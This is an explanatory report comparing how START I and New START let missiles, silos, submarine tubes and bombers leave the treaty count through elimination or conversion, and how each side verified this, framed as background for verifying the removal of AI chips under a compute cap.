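# Elimination and conversion rules in START I and New START, and what they imply for certifying the removal of AI hardware

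## What the treaties counted and how a weapon left the count

START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and of the Soviet Union, later Russia. Each treaty set numerical ceilings and gave both sides seven years to meet them. A ceiling needs a rule for when an existing weapon stops counting, so both treaties included long procedures for removing a missile launcher or a bomber from the count. These procedures specified what the owner had to do to the weapon, what the other side could see of the work, and when the count went down.

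The same question would come up under a compute cap, a proposed agreement to limit the AI chips or computing power that a party may hold or use. AI chips are processors built to train or run large AI models. To get under the cap, or to replace old chips with new ones, a party would have to show that the old chips no longer existed or could no longer do that work.

### Why launchers and not warheads

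A reentry vehicle is a cone-shaped casing that protects a nuclear warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. A ballistic missile carries one or more reentry vehicles and is fired from a launcher. A treaty could in principle count any of these, but START I and New START based their ceilings on launchers and bombers, which are large and hard to hide.

The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to START I, defines the main terms. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. Its launcher may be a silo (a fixed shaft in the ground) or a mobile launcher (a road vehicle or railcar that raises and fires the missile). Each launch tube on a ballistic missile submarine counts as a separate launcher. A heavy bomber is a bomber of a type that can fly more than 8,000 kilometres or that carries nuclear cruise missiles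 with a range above 600 kilometres.

Items also entered the count at moments an outsider could observe. Under New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*), a new silo entered the count when its owner first installed and closed the door, a submarine tube when the submarine was first afloat, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building.

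Each side watched for such events with what the treaties call national technical means. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* applies the term to systems, such as reconnaissance satellites, that a state uses to check the other's compliance. Both treaties forbade a party to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them, though they allowed ordinary cover at ICBM bases and shelters against the weather. START I also let either side ask, up to seven times a year, for the other to bring mobile launchers or bombers at chosen sites out into the open, according to the State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The other side had 12 hours to comply and had to leave them on view until 18 hours after the request.

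Satellites cannot observe stored warheads as they can launchers, and neither treaty tracked or limited warheads once they had come off deployed launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026). The US government's *START I: Article by Article Legal Analysis* confirms that a party could remove a missile's reentry vehicles before destroying the missile and keep them, along with the warheads inside. An agreement covering all types of warhead would probably need intrusive verification, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) points out. So when a weapon "left the count" under either treaty, a means of delivery was gone, but its warheads might well still be in storage.

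### The limits

The central limits of the two treaties look similar at first sight, but the units differ.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600, with each missile and its launcher counted as one unit | 700 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together | No combined limit (there was one of 110 on non-deployed mobile launchers) | 800 |
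| Warheads | 6,000, attributed by type of missile or bomber | 1,550, as actually carried on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber |
| A silo whose missile has been taken out | Still counts as loaded | Drops out of the 700 but stays in the 800 |

Under START I, the parties agreed a number of warheads for each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of launchers, instead of counting warheads directly. If the agreed number for a type was three, fifty silos for that type counted as 150 warheads, however many the missiles in them actually carried. Bombers counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads although it could carry 20, and a Soviet one counted as 8 although it could carry up to 16.

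New START replaced attribution with a count of the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, and inspectors could pick a missile at a base and check. Bombers were still counted by attribution. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have been zero, and the negotiators settled on one warhead per bomber.

START I and New START counted warheads differently, so their limits are hard to compare directly. The State Department's fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* puts the warhead ceiling 74% below that of START I. The arithmetic is correct, but part of the difference comes from the new counting method. An American cruise-missile bomber that counted as ten warheads under START I counted as one under New START, even if the aircraft had not changed.

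### Why an empty launcher still counted

START I counted every deployed launcher as if it held a missile, even if it was empty. A "deployed launcher" meant practically any silo, other than those for testing, training or space launches, and any missile tube on a submarine that had entered the water. The United States emptied its 50 Peacekeeper silos by 2005 and another 50 silos for Minuteman III missiles by 2008, but it did not destroy them. The Congressional Research Service records that all 100 still counted under START I, with the full number of attributed warheads.

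New START distinguished deployed launchers, which held a missile, from non-deployed launchers, which did not. When a crew removed a missile, for example for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to notify the other side. The total under the 700 limit fell by one, and the missile's warheads no longer counted toward the 1,550 limit.

On its own, that rule would have let a country meet both limits by lifting missiles out of several hundred launchers, storing them nearby and reloading later. Arms controllers call this sudden return "break-out". New START did not limit the number of spare missiles, although it required each side to keep them at declared sites and report their movements, and an agreed statement banned systems for rapid reloading. The 800 limit was meant to prevent this kind of break-out, as both the Arms Control Association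 and the State Department's analysis of New START explain. Negotiators originally planned two limits, one on delivery vehicles and one on warheads, and added the third during the talks.

A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could have at most 100 empty launchers and non-deployed bombers. It had to eliminate or convert any launchers beyond that limit.

### Three ways out

Both treaties kept an item in the count until its owner had followed an agreed route out. There were three.

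Elimination means using an agreed procedure to make a weapon or launcher permanently unusable for its original purpose. Under START I, this meant digging out a silo or blowing it up. The owner gave 30 days' notice and had 180 days to finish once work began.

Conversion means changing an item so that it can no longer do the job the treaty limits but can still do another, as when a nuclear bomber becomes a bomber for conventional weapons. Under START I, only bombers could be removed from the central limits by conversion, and they were still subject to a separate limit. A converted bomber no longer counted toward the limit of 1,600 but joined a group capped at 75, which also included training aircraft and former bombers refitted as tankers or reconnaissance aircraft. START I also prohibited reconversion, which meant restoring such a bomber to its nuclear role. New START dropped the cap of 75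 and allowed missile launchers, including submarine tubes, to be removed from the central limits by conversion as well.

The remaining exits come under the heading of other removal. They covered less common cases, and START I's Conversion or Elimination Protocol, in the text that the U.S. State Department (1996) issued, shows how much proof each one needed:

- A flight test uses up the missile. An ICBM built for a mobile launcher left the count once it had flown and the owner had sent a notification.
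- An item lost in an accident left the count on the date of the loss. The owner alone judged whether a loss had occurred and notified the other side.
- An item damaged beyond repair did not leave on the owner's word. The owner still had to put the wreck through the normal elimination procedure, including any inspection.
- An item could go on static display, in a museum for instance, after its owner had made it inoperable. The other side had 30 days to inspect it, and the treaty allowed no more than 20 new displays in each class: launchers, missiles, launch canisters and bombers. If the owner later took the item off display, it had to eliminate it.
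- A bomber could become a ground trainer once it had lost its vertical stabiliser or at least a third of each wing. Each side could have five of these.

Unlike the other rules, the accident rule relies on a declaration. The negotiators presumably accepted this because a country rarely loses a submarine or a heavy bomber, and repeated claims of such losses would have attracted attention.

For most of the reductions, the owner had to choose between elimination and conversion. Elimination costs money and leaves the owner with scrap or a hole in the ground, but it is easy to verify. START I gave no right to inspect the destruction of silos, because satellites could monitor it; the owner just had to leave the site unfilled for 90 days afterward. Conversion keeps an expensive aircraft or submarine in service but provides weaker evidence, since the decisive change may be inside a weapons bay where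 no satellite can see it. START I therefore required the owner to move a converted bomber straight to a viewing site, without flying it, and gave the other side 20 days to inspect it. An inspector who sees that a bomber cannot carry nuclear weapons today still does not know how long it would take to change it back.

New START's preamble calls for verification that is simpler and less costly than under START I, and the Congressional Research Service describes its conversion and elimination rules as far less demanding than START I's. These looser rules suited two governments that by then saw each other as partners of a sort. But they also left more room for argument, and Russia later objected that the American conversions of bombers and submarine launch tubes were reversible.

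Under START I, arguments of this kind went to a standing commission, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which met whenever either side asked, to settle questions of compliance and agree on additional measures. It could also fill gaps in the procedures. For example, the protocol had no method for eliminating a heavy bomber that had no tail section, so no such bomber could leave the count through elimination until the commission agreed on one. New START set up a successor, the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). Both bodies worked by agreement, so neither could overrule a party. According to the State Department's analysis of New START, if one side challenged the other's claim that a new weapon fell outside the treaty, the deploying side had to try to resolve the matter in the BCC but did not have to delay deployment in the meantime.

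### Dates

- 31 July 1991: George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev sign START I in Moscow.
- 5 December 1994: START I enters into force. Its seven-year reduction period therefore ended on 5 December 2001, the date in the US fact sheet *START II Protocol and Letters on Early Deactivation* (1997).
- 5 December 2009: START I expires after 15 years.
- 8 April 2010: The United States and Russia sign New START in Prague.
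- 5 February 2011: New START enters into force.
- 5 February 2018: The reductions fall due. Both governments announce that they have met the limits.
- 3 February 2021: The two governments agree to extend the treaty by five years, the most its text allows.
- 21 February 2023: Russia announces that it is suspending its participation. It stops exchanging data but says that it will keep to the central limits. The US State Department calls the suspension "legally invalid".
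- 5 February 2026: New START expires with no successor. Six days later, according to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials say that Russia will stay within the limits for as long as the United States does.

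## Elimination: how each kind of weapon had to be destroyed

Apart from rare cases such as accidents, a missile launcher could be removed from START I's central limits only by elimination. The procedures are in the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items Subject* (1996), or Conversion or Elimination Protocol. For each class of weapon, it specifies where the work takes place, what the crew must cut or blow up, how long the remains must stay in view, whether inspectors may come, and when the item stops counting toward the limits. Silos and mobile launchers stopped counting at or near the end of the destruction, while bombers and submar	ine launch tubes stopped counting after the first major step, with weeks or months of work still to do.

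New START covered the same weapons with less demanding procedures. An item generally stopped counting toward the treaty's limits once its owner completed the procedure and notified the other side.

### Silos

Under START I, the owner first had to move all missiles, missile containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres from the silo. According to the US government's legal analysis of *START I*, this reduced uncertainty for those monitoring by satellite. An analyst who sees a missile container beside an open silo in a satellite picture cannot tell whether the crew is dismantling the silo or loading it.

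Elimination of a silo began when the crew opened, removed or destroyed its door, and the owner then had 180 days to finish. The crew had to get rid of the door and destroy the shaft and its headworks (the structure around the top), either by digging to a depth of at least eight metres or by blasting to at least six. The silo stayed in the count, as if it held a missile, until this work was complete.

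The elimination was complete at the same moment, unless the crew also smoothed the sides of the hole for safety. START I allowed this smoothing within the same 180 days, and the owner then sent a separate notice of completion. The owner could fill the remaining shaft up to the bottom of the crater, but had to leave the crater open for 90 days. Silos used only for training did not have to be destroyed to a minimum depth, because they usually stood close to buildings.

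Under New START, an owner could still destroy a silo by digging or blasting to the depths set in START I, but it could also fill the shaft completely with rubble, earth or gravel, or devise its own method. An owner that devised its own method had to describe it to the other side, which could use the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) to raise questions and ask for a demonstration. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the owner did not have to stop work in the meantime, and the Congressional Research Service adds that the other side had no right to reject the method.

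The viewing period fell from 90 days to 60. In exchange, the other side could send inspectors within 30 days of the notice of completion, a right it had never had for silos under START I. The change of method is probably the reason, because a crater eight metres deep is easy to recognise from orbit, while a shaft full of gravel looks much like any other disturbed ground.

### The empty American silos

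The gravel option mattered most to the United States, which still had 100 empty Peacekeeper and Minuteman III silos when New START entered into force. The Peacekeeper silos were around F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, and the Minuteman III silos were near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

START I let a country keep empty silos as long as it stayed within the treaty's limits, and the approved methods of destroying them were expensive. The United States therefore left empty silos in place, even though they still counted toward its limit of 6,000 warheads. The 50 empty Peacekeeper silos in Wyoming alone counted as 500 warheads, because the Peacekeeper was a ten-warhead missile.

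Under New START the empty silos no longer counted as deployed, but they still counted toward the limit of 800. Air Force Global Strike Command listed 103 deactivated silos for elimination: the 100 in Wyoming and Montana and three test silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. With 700 deployed missiles and bombers, these silos would have put the United States three over the limit, even before counting submarines or bombers under repair.

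The Air Force chose to fill the silos in. *Peacekeeper silos to be eliminated* (F.E. Warren Air Force Base, 2013), which announced the start of work in Wyoming that August, described gravel as cheaper, faster and better for the environment than the START I methods. The Montana work began in February 2014 and ended on 5 August. Turner's *Demolition of final 'Deuce' squadron missile launcher is a New START milestone* describes how contractors buried a 110-ton silo door and filled the launch tube with dirt on the last day. The final ten sites then had to lie undisturbed for 60 days before the Air Force could formally remove them from its treaty records. Russia could shorten the wait by sending a team within the first 30 days. Other crews had already begun to pour concrete caps over the first 40 silos.

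Filling the silos at Malmstrom saved $31.5 million compared with the original estimate, which assumed that contractors would blow in the headworks, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 32*. That is about $630,000 per silo. Filling is less thorough than blowing in the headworks, since much of the shaft may survive under the fill. In principle a country could dig out the shaft, but it would also have to replace the door and rebuild the launch equipment at a site whose coordinates the other side already had. A filled silo is therefore an unpromising way to cheat.

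The United States later decided to empty 50 more silos and keep them in working order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Obama Administration Decision Weakens New START Implementation* criticised this decision because those silos would take up half of the 100 places for non-deployed launchers and bombers. Maintenance alone could fill nearly all of these places. In September 2013, 76 submarine tubes and 21 bombers, 97 in all, counted as non-deployed.

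### Mobile missiles and their launchers

A silo stays in place, but an owner can hide a mobile launcher and its spare missiles. START I therefore limited both and required the owner to destroy them in front of inspectors. It set no limit on spare missiles for silos or submarines, so an owner who dug out a silo could keep its missile. The Peacekeeper was an exception. It was based in silos, but the parties had agreed to treat it as a mobile missile because the United States had developed it with mobile basing in mind.

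To destroy a mobile missile, the owner gave 30 days' notice and removed the reentry vehicles before the inspectors arrived. The owner could also remove the guidance equipment and separate the missile into stages. The inspectors then measured the missile and read its serial number to confirm that it was the one the owner had declared.

This check was difficult for Soviet missiles, which travelled in sealed launch canisters. Soviet negotiators said the solid fuel could become unstable outside the canister's controlled climate, and they regarded missile and canister as inseparable on principle. As a compromise, the two sides agreed that if inspectors could not identify a missile, its owner had to help them, for example by letting them look through a hatch or an opening cut for the purpose. The owner had to take the missile out only if nothing else worked.

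The destruction itself went through the missile part by part:

- The crew burned or blew up any stage that still contained solid fuel.
- It crushed, flattened, blew up or cut in two the motor cases, the nozzles, the sections between stages and the front section.
- It crushed, flattened or blew up the canister, or cut it into pieces. If it cut a one-piece canister in three, each end piece had to be at least 1.5 metres long.

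To eliminate a road-mobile launcher, the crew had to remove the erector, the arm that raises the missile, and the supports that keep the vehicle level during a launch. It then cut the erector's frame in two, removed the launch equipment, and cut off the mountings and halved them. Finally, it cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle and cut that piece in two, which left the vehicle too short to carry a mobile missile. For a railcar launcher, the crew had to cut the railcar itself in half.

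The Soviet Union wanted to keep its trucks for civilian work. START I allowed any use consistent with the treaty, but forbade attaching anything that would make the chassis longer again. The American legal analysis traces this ban to the SS-23, a shorter-range missile that the 1987 INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to give up. After completing the elimination procedure on SS-23 launchers, Soviet crews welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. The analysis does not allege that they meant to fire missiles from them again, but the episode showed that a vehicle could meet an elimination standard when inspected and be altered afterwards.

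Mobile missiles and launchers stayed in the count until the last of these steps was complete.

New START shortened both procedures. The crew still cut the erector, supports and mountings off the launcher and removed the launch equipment, but it could leave the erector's frame and the chassis whole. If the owner kept using the vehicle at a site declared under the treaty, the owner had to paint it so that analysts could tell it from a working launcher in satellite images. Removing the erector disabled the launcher; the paint cannot have prevented reuse, because a crew can repaint a truck in a day.

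New START's elimination rules for solid-fuelled missiles focused on the first stage. Blowing up the first-stage motor was enough to eliminate the missile. If the owner burned out the fuel instead, it then had to cut the empty case in two or make a hole in it at least a metre wide. If it washed the fuel out, it had to crush, flatten or halve the case. Inspectors no longer watched the work but could visit within 30 days of the notice of completion. The owner could use a method of its own for silos, but not for solid-fuelled missiles or mobile launchers.

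Both treaties left the elimination of liquid-fuelled missiles largely to the owner. START I required only that the missile become inoperable for its original purpose, so the parties had to work out what counted as inoperable. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachment to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XIII* (1996), from a session of START I's compliance commission, lists what the United States would accept for Russian submarine missiles. The Russians had to remove parts of the guidance system, drain and neutralise the fuel tanks, make two holes of 10 to 15 millimetres through the nozzle of the main engine and leave the missile in the open for 60 days. For several land-based types, cutting through the fuel tank was enough. These steps were less destructive than those for mobile missiles, but an intact missile also mattered less, because START I did not limit how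 many such missiles a country could keep in storage.

### Submarine launch tubes

Submarine tubes had the longest elimination procedure under START I, and only satellites monitored it. Elimination began when the submarine was in position at a declared facility with every tube empty and every hatch open or removed. The tubes still counted as loaded then, and stopped counting once the crew had removed all the hatches and the fairings, which are the parts of the outer structure that cover the missile section.

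At that point, most of the destruction still lay ahead. The owner had two options:

- It could take the entire missile section out of the submarine, within 270 days of the start.
- It could cut out the tubes, their reinforcement, and the parts of the hull and superstructure through which they passed, within 180 days. The crew then halved the tubes and left them lying in the open near the submarine until the work was complete.

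A submarine could therefore go uncounted for months while its tubes were still in place. The risk was small because the boat had to stay in view at a known yard the whole time, and nobody could have put the hatches back without being seen.

If the owner cut out the tubes, the submarine had to stay visible for at least ten days after the notice of completion. According to the legal analysis of *START I*, this prevented the owner from keeping the ribs of the missile compartment or starting to rebuild it before the other side had seen the result. The owner could then close the hull and use the submarine for something else, such as carrying cruise missiles. Seen from above, it had to look different from a ballistic missile submarine, and it could have no vertical tube wide enough for the owner's smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile.

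New START reduced the procedure to removing the hatches, the fairings and any gas generators, which produce the gas that pushes a missile out of its tube. The tubes stopped counting once the owner had done this and sent notice. The submarine had to stay visible for 60 days, and if the owner later moved it elsewhere for scrapping, the owner had to report both the move and the end of the scrapping. In effect, the step that had removed a tube from the START I count became nearly the whole elimination procedure. The weeks of cutting that had followed under START I were no longer required, and the missile compartment could stay in the submarine. This lighter rule later became an argument in the dispute over American tube conversions.

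### Bombers

To eliminate a bomber under START I, a crew severed the tail section from the fuselage, separated the wings from the fuselage at any point and by any method, and cut the rest of the fuselage in two in the area where the wings had been attached. The bomber stopped counting toward the treaty's limits as soon as the tail was off. The owner had 60 days from that first cut to complete the others.

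Each fuselage cut had to be at a place that was "obviously not an assembly joint". If a crew separated the aircraft where the factory had joined two sections, it might be able to put them together again. A cut through continuous metal destroys the structure that carries the load. Because it had to be obvious that the cut was not at a joint, an inspector or an analyst with a satellite picture could judge it without the aircraft's blueprints. START I applied the same rule to launcher frames and segmented missile canisters.

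The 60-day deadline was necessary because the bomber left the count so early. Without the deadline, the legal analysis explains, a country could have accumulated many aircraft that no longer counted but were not fully destroyed.

Bomber inspections were mainly meant to confirm the type of bomber being destroyed. A cruise-missile bomber counted as eight or ten warheads and some other bombers as only one, so an owner might have cut up a bomber that counted as one and claimed to have eliminated a cruise-missile bomber. The other side therefore had the right to inspect a cruise-missile bomber before the first cut. Inspectors could not stay for the whole process because it took too long, but satellites could monitor the rest once they had established the type. If the other side had not used its right to an early inspection, or if the bomber was of another kind, it could inspect the remains instead.

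After an inspection, the team leader and an escort from the host country completed a written report that covered only what the inspectors had observed and measured. Officials in the inspectors' capital later studied the report and judged whether the owner had complied. Inspectors therefore did not need to argue about the law with their hosts, and both governments could refer to the same record in a dispute.

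The following example takes one American cruise-missile bomber through the START I procedure. The dates are invented, but the intervals between them come from the treaty.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 February 1996 | Russian inspectors, who gave at least 72 hours' notice of their arrival, confirm the bomber's type and category. The crew may already have removed the engines, but not the equipment that identifies the aircraft. |
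| 1 March | The crew cuts off the tail. The bomber leaves the count, and the American totals fall by one delivery vehicle and ten warheads. |
| 6 March | Last day for the United States to notify Russia of the change. |
| 20 April | The crew has separated the wings and makes the last cut through the fuselage. The United States sends notice of completion, ten days before the deadline of 30 April. |
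| 19 July | The remains have been in the open for 90 days, and the crew may take them away. |

The bomber in this example was not counted for the last 50 days before its elimination was complete, and its remains stayed visible for another 90 days. If Russia had skipped the early inspection and examined the wreck on 10 May instead, the United States could have cleared the site that same day.

New START required only one cut, which could take off a wing, take off the tail or divide the fuselage in two, again away from an assembly joint. If the crew made the cut on 1 March, the country could send notice of completion and stop counting the bomber that same day, but it had to leave the pieces visible to satellites until 30 April. Dropping the other cuts made little practical difference, since a bomber without a tail or a wing cannot fly.

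### The two treaties side by side

| Weapon | START I procedure | When it left the START I count | New START procedure | How long the remains stayed on view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo | Remove the door; dig to 8 m or blast to 6 m, within 180 days | When the crew had destroyed the door and reached the required depth | The same, or fill the shaft completely, or use the owner's own method | START I: 90 days. New START: 60 days or until inspection |
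| Mobile launcher | Remove and cut up the erector and mountings; cut 0.78 m off the chassis | After the last step, with inspectors watching | Cut off the erector, supports and mountings; leave the chassis whole; repaint it if it stays at a declared site | START I: no set period. New START: usually 60 days or until inspection |
| Solid-fuelled mobile missile | Destroy all stages, the front section and the canister | After the last step, with inspectors watching | Destroy the first-stage motor; cut the canister in two | START I: no set period. New START: usually 60 days |
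| Submarine tubes | Remove the missile section within 270 days, or the tubes and surrounding hull within 180 | When all hatches and fairings were off | Remove the hatches, fairings and any gas generators | START I: during the work, plus 10 days if the crew cut out the tubes. New START: 60 days |
| Heavy bomber | Sever the tail, wings and fuselage within 60 days | When the tail was off | Make one cut, through a wing, the tail or the fuselage | START I: 90 days or until inspection. New START: 60 days |

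### Accidents, damage and museum pieces

Sometimes a weapon is lost or damaged beyond repair before anyone starts to eliminate it. START I let the owner decide whether a weapon had been accidentally lost and give an "assumed date" for the loss, since a country may not know exactly when an item went missing. The owner also decided whether a weapon was damaged beyond repair, but it still had to make the prescribed cuts to a burnt-out bomber.

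New START removed that safeguard. A weapon damaged beyond repair now met the elimination requirement without further cutting. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* adds that "beyond repair" includes cases where the cost makes recovery or repair impractical. This turned a physical test into an economic one, which is much harder for an outsider to check. Whether a repair is too expensive depends on how badly the owner wants the weapon back, and a government that considers a repair uneconomic in peacetime might well pay for it in a crisis. The analysis does not specify who decides. Presumably the owner did, and the other side could take any doubts to the BCC.

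Static display had a similar weakness under both treaties. The owner had to make the displayed item inoperable, but START I did not specify how to do this for any particular weapon, so inspectors had no agreed standard to check it against. START I capped the number of displays, which limited the damage an owner could do by acting in bad faith.

New START also relaxed the rule for missiles used up in ground tests. Under START I, the owner of a mobile missile still had to destroy what was left after a test and admit inspectors. Under New START, firing the first stage on a test stand was enough to eliminate the missile, and the owner only had to report it.

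### Why the rules became lighter

Cost was one reason for New START's simpler rules, and the American silos show how much money was at stake. The treaty also let the owner eliminate an item at any declared facility or where it stood, which saved the expense of moving it to a special elimination site. The United States therefore had its own reasons to want simpler rules, so they were not just a concession to Russia.

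Russia's main complaint was about the START I restrictions on mobile missiles. Only Russia had such missiles, so the restrictions affected it alone, and the Congressional Research Service reports that it pressed for relief for that reason. The PIR Center (2021), a Russian research institute, describes a similar dispute in the wider talks. The American side at first wanted to keep the most intrusive measures, such as perimeter monitoring at missile plants and unlimited exchange of flight-test data. Russian negotiators saw no value in these measures because they did not verify any specific provision of New START. This dispute was about monitoring rather than methods of destruction, so it only suggests why Russia might also have wanted simpler elimination rules.

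The United States had also become less worried that Russia would cheat. By 2010 it had tracked Russian mobile missiles entering and leaving the force for 15 years. The Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding fewer than ten, and some estimates suggested that it would struggle to keep even the permitted 700 deployed. If so, it had little reason to hide extra missiles. The Congressional Research Service also considered it implausible that Russian crews, who had never practised reloading mobile launchers in the field, would do so during a nuclear war.

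These are reasonable arguments, but most of them depend on the circumstances of the time. Production rates and political relations can change within the life of a treaty, while the damage to a cut-open submarine hull remains. START I's extra steps gave each side some protection against such changes, because restoring a weapon meant replacing several destroyed parts instead of one. New START gave up much of that protection for submarine tubes and mobile launchers. It also no longer had inspectors present while mobile missiles and launchers were destroyed, so they had to rely on what they could see afterwards.

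Some American critics objected to the treaty more broadly. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* complained of a "gutting" of START I's verification provisions and cited what it regarded as a pattern of Russian violations of earlier treaties. The complaint about verification is too general to count for much against the elimination rules, and silos are a counterexample, since New START gave inspectors access to them that START I had not.

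### Disputes over START I eliminations

The clearest official account of an elimination going wrong concerns the welded SS-23 launchers, which fell under the INF Treaty. The official documents on START I mostly show the two sides clearing up doubts before they became accusations. One case in 1996 concerned a plant at Perm that Russia proposed for eliminating solid-fuelled missiles. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Russia gave assurances that the work there would follow the treaty. The American delegation welcomed the assurances but warned that bringing even a few mobile missiles to Perm without observing the treaty's rules on location would be inconsistent with those assurances.

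Russia made a more serious charge against the United States in August 1998, accusing it of improperly destroying MX (Peacekeeper) missiles, according to Russian press accounts summarised by the Arms Control Association (1998). The Peacekeeper counted as a mobile missile, so the detailed START I procedure applied to it. The summary does not specify which step the United States allegedly got wrong. An American official declined to discuss the details but said that the United States believed it was complying. The compliance commission was still discussing the matter that autumn, and without an official finding the charge remains an allegation.

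In July 2010, the State Department issued its first compliance report in five years, which covered START I up to the treaty's expiry. It found that Russia had complied overall, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. Earlier American complaints had included missing flight-test data, mobile launchers that Russia had not properly declared and launchers outside their permitted areas. The undeclared launchers were the most relevant to elimination, because an owner has no duty to destroy a weapon that was never counted.

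## The standard for conversion and how the other side checked it

A converted bomber or submarine stays in service, so the other side has no wreckage to inspect. New START therefore needed a written test for conversion and a way for inspectors to confirm years later that an item still met it. The test is in Section I of Part Three of the treaty's Protocol, and the checks are in Part Five and an annex on inspections.

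### What the owner had to achieve

Section I sets different tests for elimination and conversion. An eliminated weapon had to be inoperable, so that its owner could no longer use it as a strategic weapon. A converted item only had to be "incapable" of the use that the treaty limited. A silo or submarine tube had to be unable to launch a ballistic missile, and a bomber had to be unable to use nuclear weapons. The owner also had to carry out the conversion so "that the other Party can confirm the results of the conversion".

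The Protocol let an owner choose any one of several conversion methods. For a submarine tube, the owner could reduce the height or diameter until the tube could no longer hold the smallest missile in its submarine force, remove components needed for a launch, or devise its own procedure. For a bomber, it could use either of two listed procedures or devise its own. To eliminate a tube or a bomber, however, the owner had to use a listed method. Owners therefore had more discretion over conversion, which left more of the weapon intact, than over elimination.

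An owner that devised its own procedure followed the same steps as for silos. It had to describe the procedure no later than five days after starting work, and demonstrate it in the BCC if the other side found it ambiguous or inadequate. The BCC would then record the procedure, and the owner could use it on other items of the same type.

According to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, this demonstration could consist entirely of descriptions, diagrams, drawings and photographs, and experts would visit the site only if both sides agreed. The owner did not have to stop work in the meantime, so it could finish converting an item before the other side had seen any evidence that the method worked.

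### What the text left out

Section I does not require conversion to be irreversible. "Incapable" describes an item's current condition, and the text sets no minimum for the money, time and visible activity needed to restore it. A tube half full of concrete and a tube missing one replaceable part both meet the standard, because neither can launch a missile.

New START also dropped START I's ban on reconverting bombers. The State Department's analysis notes that an owner could reconvert a submarine tube and declare it as a launcher again. The tube would then count toward the treaty's limits, and the owner would be in violation only if it exceeded those limits or failed to declare the reconversion. In effect, New START treated conversion as reversible, which is why inspectors had a right to keep checking converted items.

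As with silos, the other side had no veto over the owner's method. The text goes straight from the demonstration to the recording of the procedure, with no rule for a demonstration that fails to convince. The BCC worked by agreement, so a dissatisfied party could presumably refuse to record the procedure. Refusing would not have put the item back in the count, because an item left the count when its owner completed the conversion and sent notice. The treaty had no arbitrator and no separate category for disputed items, so a deadlock favoured the owner.

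There is no public sign that the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) ever recorded a conversion procedure. The Pentagon's website has eight BCC decisions, one for each year from 2012 to 2019. All eight are about exchanging telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a flight test, on one launch per side. The commission may have recorded conversion procedures in documents that the governments kept confidential.

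These gaps probably come from the same causes as the lighter elimination rules, better relations and concern about cost, rather than from careless drafting. The Congressional Research Service observed that the parties cared far less about closing off possible evasion schemes than about continued cooperation and openness. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, understood that the treaty lacked specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the expense of conversion and elimination under START I. If so, Russia helped create the loose standard it later objected to.

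### Two readings of the right to confirm

The Congressional Research Service reads the treaty as giving the other party no right to refuse the owner's method. Under the State Department's analysis, the owner may continue during a discussion in the BCC, which supports this reading. The Congressional Research Service works for Congress, and the State Department prepared its analysis for the Senate's ratification debate, so Russia did not agree to either interpretation.

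Podvig gave a different reading in April 2018 on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He argued that a right to confirm the results implies that the other side has to agree that the procedure worked. On this view, a tube that could take a missile again after modest work is still an empty launcher and should count toward the limit of 800. He acknowledged that the treaty does not state this explicitly and that nothing in it requires a demonstration to be convincing. After a reader pointed him to the Protocol's list of methods, which allows an owner to convert a tube by removing launch equipment alone, he softened his position further but still thought Russia had a point.

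The two readings partly concern different things, since the Congressional Research Service addresses the choice of method and Podvig addresses the result. A government could be entitled to proof that a method had worked even if it had no power to block that method.

How much proof the owner must provide depends on the word "can". On a narrow reading, the other side "can confirm" a conversion if it has access to the item and there is something relevant to see. The owner has then met its obligation, even if the other side's government remains unpersuaded. Other parts of the inspection rules support this reading. If inspectors found an object inside a converted tube, for example, the host had to demonstrate "to the satisfaction of the inspectors" that it was not the first stage of a missile. A similar rule covered objects on a bomber that the host declared to be non-nuclear. The negotiators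 therefore knew how to make the other side's satisfaction the test, but they did not do so for conversion.

Podvig's reading fits the purpose of the clause better, because a right to confirm is of little use if the owner can choose a change whose effect outsiders cannot judge. The State Department's analysis also gives his reading some support. It says that an owner may put a converted item to other uses after "confirmation of the completion of conversion", but does not explain whose confirmation this means or what happens if the other side withholds it.

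On balance, the text supports the narrow reading. An owner had to leave evidence that a competent inspector could examine, but it did not have to convince the inspector's government. Under that reading, an easily reversed conversion could comply with the treaty and still give the other side good reason to worry.

### Notices and the first exhibition

Checking began with written notices, before any work on the weapon. The two governments exchanged them through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices that handle arms control messages.

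| Step | When | What the other side received |
|---|---|---|
| Annual plan | Within the first 20 days of the calendar year | Numbers and types of weapons due for conversion or elimination that year |
| Notice of intent | At least 30 days before work began | Warning that a conversion was coming |
| Notice of start | Within 5 days after work began | The procedure the owner was using |
| Notice of completion | Within 5 days after work ended | The start of a 30-day inspection window |
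| Exhibition | Once, after the first conversion of each type | A view of the converted item, with photographs and measurements |
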